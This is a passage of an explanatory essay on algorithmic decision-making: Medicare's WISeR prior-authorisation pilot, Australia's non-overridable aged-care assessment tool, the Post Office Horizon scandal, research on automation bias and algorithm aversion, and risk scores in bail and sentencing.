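Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has historically asked doctors to get permission in advance for only a few procedures. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began testing wider use of these checks in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), is due to run until the end of 2031 and covers 13 services, including steroid injections in the spine, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds.

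Six technology companies, one for each state, assess the requests with the help of AI. A doctor can skip the request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* bases the payment for each qualifying refusal on the average amount that Medicare spends on the service in that region, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the quality of the company's work. The company gets nothing for a refusal that a doctor or patient later overturns. It can collect only once per patient for a given service, and it pays for its own review of every resubmission.

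Invented figures can illustrate how strong the incentive is. Suppose a procedure costs $1,000, the company's share is $200, and it receives 100 requests that it should approve. If it approves them all, it earns nothing. If it refuses them all and doctors get 30 of the refusals reversed, it still collects on 70. CMS can cut the company's pay for poor quality, but the records show that low scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued for them. With the full 10% cut, the company would earn 70 × $180, or $12,600, before its costs.

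Much depends on how many wrong refusals people manage to reverse, and on whether CMS uses its stronger powers, such as withholding all payment or ending a company's contract. The advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* quotes CMS's own actuary as warning that companies keeping up to 25% of the savings would have "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

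CMS's main response is to require a licensed clinician to examine every proposed refusal and confirm that the request fails Medicare's criteria. Approvals need no such check, so the human effort goes where a mistake would hurt the patient. But clinical review doesn't change the payment formula, so the company still earns money only if the clinician agrees to refuse.

The first records from the EFF's lawsuit became public in October 2026 and mostly cover the programme's first three months. Two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in that period. One of the six companies, Virtix Health, which handles Washington, refused more requests than it approved. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS wrote to Virtix in March about "denial patterns that raise questions" over whether it was following the programme's guidance.

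CMS chose these services because it suspected overuse, so a high refusal rate doesn't prove that the refusals were wrong. Much of the trouble in the records looks like ordinary disorganisation. Companies were supposed to answer within three days, but Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter in early February, some of them 23 days old, and one request elsewhere went unanswered for 83 days. Innovaccer, in Ohio, was probably not interested only in refusals, since it warned CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was.

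Delay can stop treatment without anyone deciding to refuse it. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who had for several years driven two and a half hours each way for a quarterly spinal injection. In 2026 he made the trip, learned that he now needed approval, and had to make a second trip for the injection. When the clinic asked him to come a third time to fill in a form about how he felt, he didn't go.

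The best evidence on the overall effect comes from a research letter by health-policy researchers Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. HealthDay (2026) summarises their method and results. They compared how use of services changed in the six pilot states and in the rest of the country between the period before the launch (2024 and 2025) and the period after it (January to June 2026). They attributed any larger fall in the pilot states to WISeR.

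| Service | Change in monthly visits, relative to other states | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −109.6 | −15.0% |
| Other covered services | −56.3 | −19.5% |

Services that didn't need approval showed no significant change, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. That makes it less likely that something else was reducing medical care in those states. The drop presumably includes refusals, treatments still awaiting a decision, and cases in which the doctor or patient didn't bother to ask. The study can't establish whether patients lost wasteful care or care they needed. Neprash acknowledged this and called it the key question. Answering it would take medical records and follow-up of the patients, because a bill for an injection looks the same whether or not the patient needed it.

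The agency has a serious case for trying something. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which encourages them to do too much, and unnecessary procedures expose patients to cost and infection. The health department's inspector general found that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes had risen nearly 700% in two years. CMS also points out that the pilot leaves the coverage rules unchanged and excludes emergencies and services where delay would pose a substantial risk. On this view, WISeR uses a financial incentive to refuse care to counter the incentive to provide too much. But patients have no assurance that the two will balance at the right amount of care, and the company with the incentive to refuse never meets them.

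Opponents in Congress have not managed to stop WISeR. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that CMS should have submitted the notice launching the pilot to Congress before it took effect. It also found that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. In June a House committee approved a ban on funding the pilot, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The temporary spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on 11 December 2026, so the next budget negotiation gives its critics another chance. CMS still plans to expand the pilot, and a 2025 planning document lists cancer treatment and MRI scans among the services it might add.

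### Software that allows no departure

Case managers at NaviHealth could at least ask for more days of care, but assessors in Australian aged care had no power to change the result even when they were sure it was wrong.

Australia's Support at Home programme, which began in November 2025, pays for services such as nursing, cleaning and help with washing so that older people can stay in their homes. An assessor talks to the person and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. Fixed rules in the software turn the answers into one of eight ongoing funding levels, worth about A$11,000 to A$78,000 a year. The assessor could not override the result.

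There is a decent argument for this design. If assessors can choose the level, two people with the same needs may get different amounts because one had a more generous assessor or a more persuasive relative. Fixed rules remove that kind of luck and let the government predict what the programme will cost.

But they do this by assuming that the form captures everything that matters. The home-care assessment that recorded no foot problems for an amputee shows how badly a form can misrepresent someone's needs. An assessor who sees that the level of care is too low can accept it or exaggerate the answers to get a higher one. Exaggerating may help that person, but it gives the government false data about what its clients need. It also favours people whose assessors are willing to bend the rules, so the care people receive again depends partly on who assesses them.

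Banning overrides also deprives the institution of information. If assessors could override the tool but had to write down why, officials would soon have a list of the situations it handles badly. Without that list, officials depend on complaints from people who are old and often ill, and who may not know what level they should have received.

The problem surfaced as people asked for reviews of their funding levels, the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation, and a bill in the Senate proposed letting assessors override the tool. A review helps the person who asks for it, usually after months of managing with too little care. An override would let the assessor correct the mistake before the decision takes effect, so the bill matters more than a faster review process would. Overrides would work best if assessors had to record their reasons, so that the government could check whether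 they were correcting errors or simply being generous.

### The presumption that the computer was right

In the British Post Office scandal, courts sent people to prison using a computer system's output as evidence. From 1999, the Post Office installed an accounting system called Horizon, built by Fujitsu, in its branches. Most of these branches were run by independent shopkeepers known as subpostmasters. Their contracts made them responsible for losses caused by carelessness or error, but the Post Office demanded that they make up any shortfall Horizon showed. Many paid with their own savings. The Post Office could also bring criminal prosecutions itself, and it brought hundreds of them over the next decade and a half.

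Seema Misra ran a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey. Horizon kept showing shortfalls there, and she covered them with her own money and money she borrowed. The Post Office charged her with stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers argued that the software might be at fault and asked repeatedly for more of its data. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence in support of the system, and in October 2010 a jury convicted her. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. Afterwards a Post Office lawyer wrote to colleagues celebrating the verdict and hoping it would discourage others from blaming Horizon.

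The law made such a defence difficult. Until 2000, anyone in England and Wales who wanted to use a computer record as criminal evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, had recommended dropping this requirement because it was burdensome and because the Commission thought most computer errors were easy to spot. Parliament repealed it, and the courts returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise.

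In principle, a defendant can rebut the presumption by producing some evidence of a fault. This may be manageable with a speed camera or a set of scales. With Horizon, the evidence was in error logs and engineers' reports held by Fujitsu and the Post Office. Subpostmasters needed those records to cast doubt on the software, but had trouble persuading a court to order their release without first casting doubt on it.

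The rising number of shortfalls didn't settle whether the software worked either, though it seems to have reassured people. Apparent thefts will increase if a new accounting system catches thieves whom the paper records missed, but also if the system makes mistakes. Someone who presumes that the software works will see a growing list of dishonest subpostmasters, and each conviction will make the next accusation look more plausible.

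The technical evidence was not examined properly until more than 500 subpostmasters brought a civil case. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction, along with 38 others. It found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall shown in Horizon as a real loss and leaving the defendant to explain it.

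A public inquiry led by the retired judge Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It found that Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could produce errors, while the Post Office kept insisting that the system's data were accurate. The inquiry estimated that about 1,000 people across the United Kingdom had been wrongly convicted. At least 13 people may have taken their own lives.

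Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in May 2024 but did not change the presumption. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to change it. Restoring the old rule would require prosecutors to prove the reliability of every phone, breathalyser and card reader involved in a case, which could make routine trials unmanageable. A narrower rule could apply to complex systems such as Horizon and require whoever relies on them to disclose known faults and error logs from the start. The narrower rule seems better, because the defendant's basic problem was getting information that the prosecutor already had.

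### Why going along can be reasonable

Some people in these cases acted dishonestly. But a faulty system can keep running without dishonesty, because the person who would have to challenge it usually bears the burden of doing so, while somebody else gets most of the benefit.

An institution can save money by following a system that is wrong. When Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, nH Predict forecast a nursing home stay of 15 days, and UnitedHealthcare stopped paying soon afterwards. Her daughter made about 100 phone calls and kept her in the home, where the bill reached almost $40,000 before a judge ruled that the insurer should pay it. A family with less money, or less confidence in winning, might sensibly have taken her home. An insurer that loses an appeal mostly pays for care it would otherwise have paid for earlier, and it keeps the savings from everyone who gave up.

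Workload also pushes staff to accept the system's forecasts. One NaviHealth case manager had 27 patients on an ordinary day and had recently had 40. Preparing a good argument for a longer stay takes time from the other patients, and former staff said that reviewers refused most such requests anyway. In a doubtful case, a case manager may well help patients more by accepting the forecast and spending the time on someone else.

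Blame also discourages employees from overriding the system, because a wrong override is a personal mistake, whereas following a wrong output is the same mistake everyone else makes. Suppose a wrong override would get an employee into five times as much trouble with managers as following a wrong output. If *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, overriding is better for the employee only when *p* is greater than 5 × (1 − *p*), or above 5/6. An employee who was 80% sure that the system was wrong would still be better off personally following it. Employees can have this incentive without any special trust in computers, although people often have that too.

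Employers can make staff more willing to override a system by protecting those who give good reasons for doing so. According to the former employees, NaviHealth instead counted even justified extensions against their targets.

Vendors have reasons not to publish their error rates, which competitors and lawyers could use against them, and a customer that has built its procedures around the product may prefer not to ask. NaviHealth has published no study of how well nH Predict performs in practice. A hospital employee in Massachusetts who asked insurers to explain their refusals told Ross and Herman that the usual answer was "That's proprietary." Without the data, a doctor can argue that one patient needs more time but can't show that the forecasts are generally too short. An official who suspects a wider problem also lacks the data, and would have to justify an expensive replacement on the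 basis of a few complaints.

Each person can also believe that a later check will catch the mistake. When families shouted at Amber Lynch, she told them she was only the messenger and that one of NaviHealth's physicians made the final decision. Other NaviHealth staff had complained in 2021 about a physician who kept overturning their recommendations for more care. Their supervisor told them to keep documenting their cases as well as they could, and added the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing".

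## Why do people accept a machine's wrong answer?

NaviHealth's case managers had a target to meet, and the officials who ran Robodebt had savings to deliver. People accept wrong answers from software even without such pressures. Psychologists have studied this tendency, called automation bias, since the 1990s, at first mainly in aviation, where computers were taking over much of the monitoring that pilots had done.

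### Wrong alerts and missing alerts

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they act on a wrong output despite evidence against it. For example, a caseworker might stop a payment flagged for a mismatch that payslips in the file explain. People make an error of omission when they fail to act because the system didn't alert them, as when a caseworker passes an unflagged file with an obvious problem on its first page.

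In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) studied how people use a computer's advice in a simulated flight task. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), they recruited 80 students and gave half of them a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. The students without it did better, presumably because they kept watching the instruments. Those who had it missed events that it failed to announce and followed recommendations that the instruments contradicted.

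Mosier, Skitka and Heers ran a similar test with professional pilots. When the pilots later described their decisions, they tended to remember signs they would have expected to see but that had never appeared. If officials' memories work the same way, an official who justifies following the software in writing can sincerely cite evidence that wasn't there.

People also check a system less as they come to trust it, and their reasons can be sensible. Suppose a system makes one mistake in every 200 cases. Someone who carefully checks 100 cases has about a 61% chance of finding nothing wrong, and may reasonably decide to use the time for something else. Once they stop checking, they are unlikely to see the mistakes that would change their mind. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), called such excessive reliance "misuse".

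In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
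|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

Missing alerts may be harder to guard against than false ones. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the British breast screening service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI, and they looked less closely at those images, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that the same readers coped well with false alarms. The size of the drop is uncertain because the study had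 only ten readers and a test set full of AI errors. But the difference matters for any agency whose staff concentrate on flagged files, because they will at least see a file that was flagged by mistake.

### Confident answers from a chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people puzzles in which a wrong answer springs to mind. In a famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In three experiments, the 1,372 participants could consult a chatbot or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation.

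In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. These figures include the nearly half of puzzles on which they never opened the chat. When they did consult it and it was wrong, they adopted its answer about 80% of the time. They were also more confident than people working alone (77 against 65 on a 100-point scale), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

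Sometimes the best response is to admit ignorance. A caseworker who says the file doesn't settle the matter can ask for another document. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test whether AI advice makes people less willing to admit ignorance. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon, because the language model they used nearly always got these wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question.

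In one of the experiments, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could ask the AI. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. Some people must therefore have given up answers they would otherwise have got right, as well as guessing where they would have declined. Average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 in the experiment that measured it. People also rarely declined when the advice appeared without their asking for it. The experiments don't show whether people are as reluctant to say "I don't know" when the AI is usually right, though their reluctance would do less harm in that case.

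Even doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically can be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had all taken a 20-hour AI course that included this training. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free recommendations.

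The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show that bad advice left doctors worse off than no advice. It also had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

### Giving up on an algorithm too soon

People can also wrongly reject a machine's answer. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, for example of how well business students would do. People who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

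Automation bias and aversion are compatible, and which one appears may depend partly on whether people find out about the machine's errors. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. When these participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% for those who got neither pay nor feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones and had not simply become more distrustful. An official who never learns how a case turned out is probably at more risk of automation bias than of aversion.

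People also make mistakes when they ignore good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that physicians may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but did not measure either.

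### What makes people defer more or less

People make more mistakes under time pressure, but Shaw and Nave did not find that they deferred more to a chatbot. A 30-second limit cut accuracy on puzzles done without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. People who consulted the chatbot adopted its wrong answers at about the same rate with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). Time pressure may matter more in an office, where reading the file takes much longer than reading the score.

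People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. But Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, so using the chatbot may have increased their trust.

Pay and feedback did not remove the damage from wrong advice. Participants who received them solved 64.2% of puzzles without the chatbot and 45.5% when it was available but wrong, a gap of about 19 points. The others did worse in both cases, but their gap was smaller, at about 12 points (42.4% and 30.7%). Marcoccia and colleagues paid people 10 cents for a right answer, charged them 10 cents for a wrong one, and reminded them of this at every question. People with AI then answered "I don't know" 8% of the time, up from 2%, but people without AI who faced the same stakes did so 41% of the time.

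Expertise seems to protect people better against an AI's false alarms than against its failures to raise an alarm. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers working alone rated 63% of the scans on which the AI raised a false alarm as clear, but only 23% when they used the AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as clear both times. The British screening readers were also experienced, but they still missed cancers that the AI had not flagged.

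It is unclear whether accountability reduces these errors. When Mosier and colleagues made pilots accountable for their performance, it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. In a study of two-person crews, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission (following a wrong prompt) but not errors of omission (missing a problem the system didn't flag), and that two people were as likely as one to miss a problem. Alberdi (2009) argues that the term "over-reliance" can mislead because it encourages employers to prescribe training when errors with alerting systems have several causes.

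### Explanations can help and mislead

Explanations can help people reject an AI's wrong advice, but they may also make people more likely to accept it. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 people who classified prices with AI advice, some of whom also saw which features had influenced each recommendation. The explanations made the system seem more transparent, which directly reduced the adoption of false advice. But they also led people to trust the AI's competence more and to place more of the responsibility on it, and both changes were associated with adopting more false advice. The study assigned explanations at random but only measured trust and responsibility, so it's less certain that those caused the extra errors.

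Medical studies also disagree about whether explanations help. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI assisted mammography interpretation*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The experiment's summary reports automation bias of 36% when the AI's suggestions were deliberately incorrect, and about 17% when the system also highlighted the parts of the image behind its suggestion. But *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove the harm that biased advice did to clinicians' accuracy. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when a clinician can check its output easily, for instance by looking at the marked spot. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why visual explanations failed in the second experiment.

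A language model's explanation may be a list of sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. They then saw an AI's answer with its citations, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own.

When the AI was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians switched to its answer 77% of the time if a citation seemed to support it and 34% of the time if none did. When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases where a citation seemed to support the AI, compared with 23 of 25 cases where none did, though these samples are small. Relying on citations was reasonable, because the AI was right on 93% of the questions where a citation supported its answer and on 66% of the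 others, but it misled physicians when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer.

Warning people about a particular answer may work better than giving them a reason to believe it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, in which half of ChatGPT's recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, derived from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher. The method fails if the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, because the light would then be green.

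### When following the machine reduces errors

These experiments show that people can be misled, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens at work. Participants mostly risked nothing or a few cents, and the doctors were not treating real patients. The advice was also wrong far more often than most institutions would tolerate. Field studies of judges and admissions officers, and a trial with professional analysts and an AI agent, come closer to real decisions.

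People also follow bad advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from a machine. People can't verify everything, and relying on a source that is usually right often helps. In a Swedish screening trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, without more false alarms.

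The dermatology study gives enough detail to work out when deferring to the AI reduces errors. Its physicians gave 736 answers. In 171 cases the AI was right and the physician was initially wrong, in 48 the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong, and in 44 both were wrong. The first row of the table counts the errors that physicians made alone, those that remained after they saw the AI's answer, and those they would have made by always copying it. The second row shows a hypothetical case that swaps the records of the physicians and the AI, so that the physicians are more accurate, and assumes that they would change their minds at the same rates.

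| Errors in 736 answers | Physician alone | Physician with AI | Always copying the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI more accurate (actual study) | 215 | 128 | 92 |
| Physician more accurate (hypothetical) | 92 | about 122 | 215 |

In the actual study, physicians would have made fewer errors if they had accepted the advice more often. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones, but they also rejected a lot of good advice. In the hypothetical case, the same willingness to change their answers would have added about 30 errors.

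However, the table treats all errors as equally bad. In the actual study, always copying the AI would have corrected 171 answers and spoiled 48. If each spoiled answer did more than about 3.6 times as much harm as each correction did good, the physicians would have done better to ignore the AI. A benefits agency may face that kind of imbalance, because a family can lose its home when the agency wrongly stops a payment, while missing one small overpayment costs the state a little money.

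Users can't easily judge any of this from experience. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, AI advice improved the accuracy of 65 students and worsened that of 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, so they noticed that it had changed their answers but apparently couldn't tell whether the change was an improvement. Chanda and colleagues could count the errors because they had an answer key. A benefits office would have to investigate a sample of its cases, including some the software never flagged, to find out which row of the table it was in.

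## Do professionals follow the scores, and should they?

Outside the laboratory, professionals often go against a score, sometimes so often that it hardly affects their decisions. This is reassuring only if their own judgement is better than the score. Results differ between studies comparing the two, partly because nobody can observe what would have happened if some of the decisions had been different.

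### Two scores for the same applicant

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports the cleanest test of a score's influence, an experiment on 19,545 applications to a highly selective US university during the 2022 admissions cycle. The university had made standardised tests optional during the pandemic, applications were rising, and admissions officers wanted another quick signal of an applicant's strength. The researchers supplied software trained on past admissions decisions to predict each applicant's chance of getting in. Officers saw the prediction as a score from 1 to 10 beside the rest of the file.

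Comparing scores with decisions would not have shown how much the scores influenced the officers. Admission rates rose steadily with the score, but they would probably have done so even if no officer had looked at it, because the officers and the software were judging the same grades and essays. Deliberately lowering the score shown on some applicants' files would show whether the score itself affected decisions, but it would be unfair to those applicants.

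Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by building two models. Both used the same method and kinds of information, but one was trained on one year of past applications and the other on two. They were about equally accurate, with AUCs of roughly 81% and 82% on that year's early applicants, but they gave different scores to 73% of the applicants in the experiment. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers would see, and the officers didn't know which model it came from. Applicants shown with the higher of their two scores were therefore similar, on average, to applicants shown with the lower one. If the university admitted more of the first group, the difference in displayed scores must have been the reason.

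The two models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants. The university admitted about 4.4% of them when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The effect didn't become larger or more consistent when the two scores were further apart. There was also no clear effect among applicants who received a 9 or 10 from at least one model, who had the best chance of admission.

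This is good evidence that the officers weren't simply obeying the score, but weaker evidence that the score had no influence, because the data are compatible with an effect of up to about one percentage point. At a university this selective, one point would raise an applicant's chance of admission from 4% to 5%, a relative increase of a quarter. Officers also saw a score for every applicant, so the experiment can't show whether having a score at all changed their decisions. They may have ignored the scores, or taken them seriously but treated a 6 and a 7 as much the same.

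The university's procedures probably helped. No applicant automatically advanced or dropped out because of the score, and officers used it only as a rough guide to which files to read early or look at again. If the office had rejected everyone who scored below 4, the choice of model would have decided some applications, no matter how independent the officers were.

### Bail and sentencing

Courts often give judges a recommendation as well as a score. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a formula used in dozens of US jurisdictions, takes an arrested person's age and criminal history and rates how likely they are to miss a court date, be arrested again, or be arrested for a violent crime. Local rules then turn the ratings into a recommendation about whether to require cash bail, which is money the person must deposit before being released.

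Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA between mid-2017 and the end of 2019 by giving it to judges in a randomly chosen half of bail hearings. *Man and machine* (2026), a survey of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes this as the first randomised field trial of how such tools affect judges. The preliminary report by Imai and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found little overall effect on their decisions.

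*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. Court officials moved modestly towards the tool's recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of a new arrest, officials released 45% without cash bail when they had the PSA and 58% when they didn't. But the share of people arrested again was almost identical (28% with the PSA and 27% without), and missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly.

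In a similar trial in four Utah counties, judges disagreed with the tool far more. They decided from paper files, without a hearing, and were much harsher than the PSA's recommendations. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports the decisions in 9,855 cases. When the PSA recommended release without cash bail, judges who hadn't seen the recommendation released about 20% of people, and judges who had seen it released about 28%. The recommendation therefore had some influence, but judges who saw it still rejected almost three-quarters of its release recommendations.

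Virginia's courts began using a risk score in the early 2000s when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. A low score came with a recommendation for an alternative to jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people just above and below the cutoff, who were nearly alike except for the recommendation. Those who just qualified for an alternative were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. However, fewer than half of all the people recommended for an alternative got one, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The state ended up incarcerating about as many nonviolent offenders as before, and there was no robust evidence that fewer of them reoffended.

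Judges departed from the Virginia scores most systematically when the defendant was young. Young people reoffend more often, so the formula rated them as higher risk, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. After Virginia introduced the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. Stevenson and Doleac calculate that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. Whether that is a good trade depends on the purpose of sentencing, which better predictions of reoffending can't determine.

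### Recommendations and blame

A recommendation can change decisions even when it contains no new information. In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges not set money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges already had access to a prediction of each defendant's risk, so *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used the change to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction.

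Decisions not to set money bail rose by about 50% in low- and moderate-risk cases relative to high-risk cases, for which the state had added no such recommendation. Part of this increase may have come from the new policy's requirement that judges consider the risk level, which Albright estimates they had already been doing in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, Albright attributes an increase of 30 to 40% in borderline cases to the recommendation alone. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whom a judge could recognize as low-risk without software.

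Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the judges' liability. If a judge follows it and releases someone who then commits a crime, some of the blame falls on whoever designed it. Similarly, judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who wouldn't have. Virginia's separate score for sex offenders could only authorise longer sentences, but their sentences fell after the state introduced it, perhaps because a low score gave judges some political protection. Neither study measured blame directly, but the explanation fits both results. If it is right, a recommendation to detain people could protect harsh judges in the same way.

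In a policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the median Kentucky judge still overruled the recommended default about two-thirds of the time. The release rate rose by 4 percentage points, but would have risen by 37 if judges had always followed the default. This is compatible with Albright's larger figure because hers is a relative increase and counts decisions about money bail, not releases. Some of the people who benefited from those decisions would have paid bail and been released anyway.

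These departures did not affect everyone equally. In a 2019 study of Kentucky, which Lee and colleagues summarise, Albright found that judges were more likely to replace the lenient default with harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. Judges' discretion therefore widened the racial gap in detention. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide change in racial disparities, but disparities grew in the courts where the scores had the most influence. One reason was that judges there were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

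### The case for trusting the formula

The argument for following scores is much older than today's software. *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), by the psychologist Paul Meehl, reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical rules. The rules did at least as well in almost all of them. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that statistical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies, while the experts were substantially better in only 6 to 16%.

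A formula has the advantage of giving the same answer whenever it gets the same facts. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In similar cases, individual magistrates ruled consistently with their own earlier decisions about 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or under. A consistent rule can still be wrong, but a defendant's freedom shouldn't depend this much on which magistrate is on duty.

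The best recent evidence for using a score comes from a Swedish breast-screening trial, whose full results appear in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026). The software marked suspicious areas and rated each mammogram for risk, so that one radiologist could read most of the scans and two could read the riskiest. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read every scan without it. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload.

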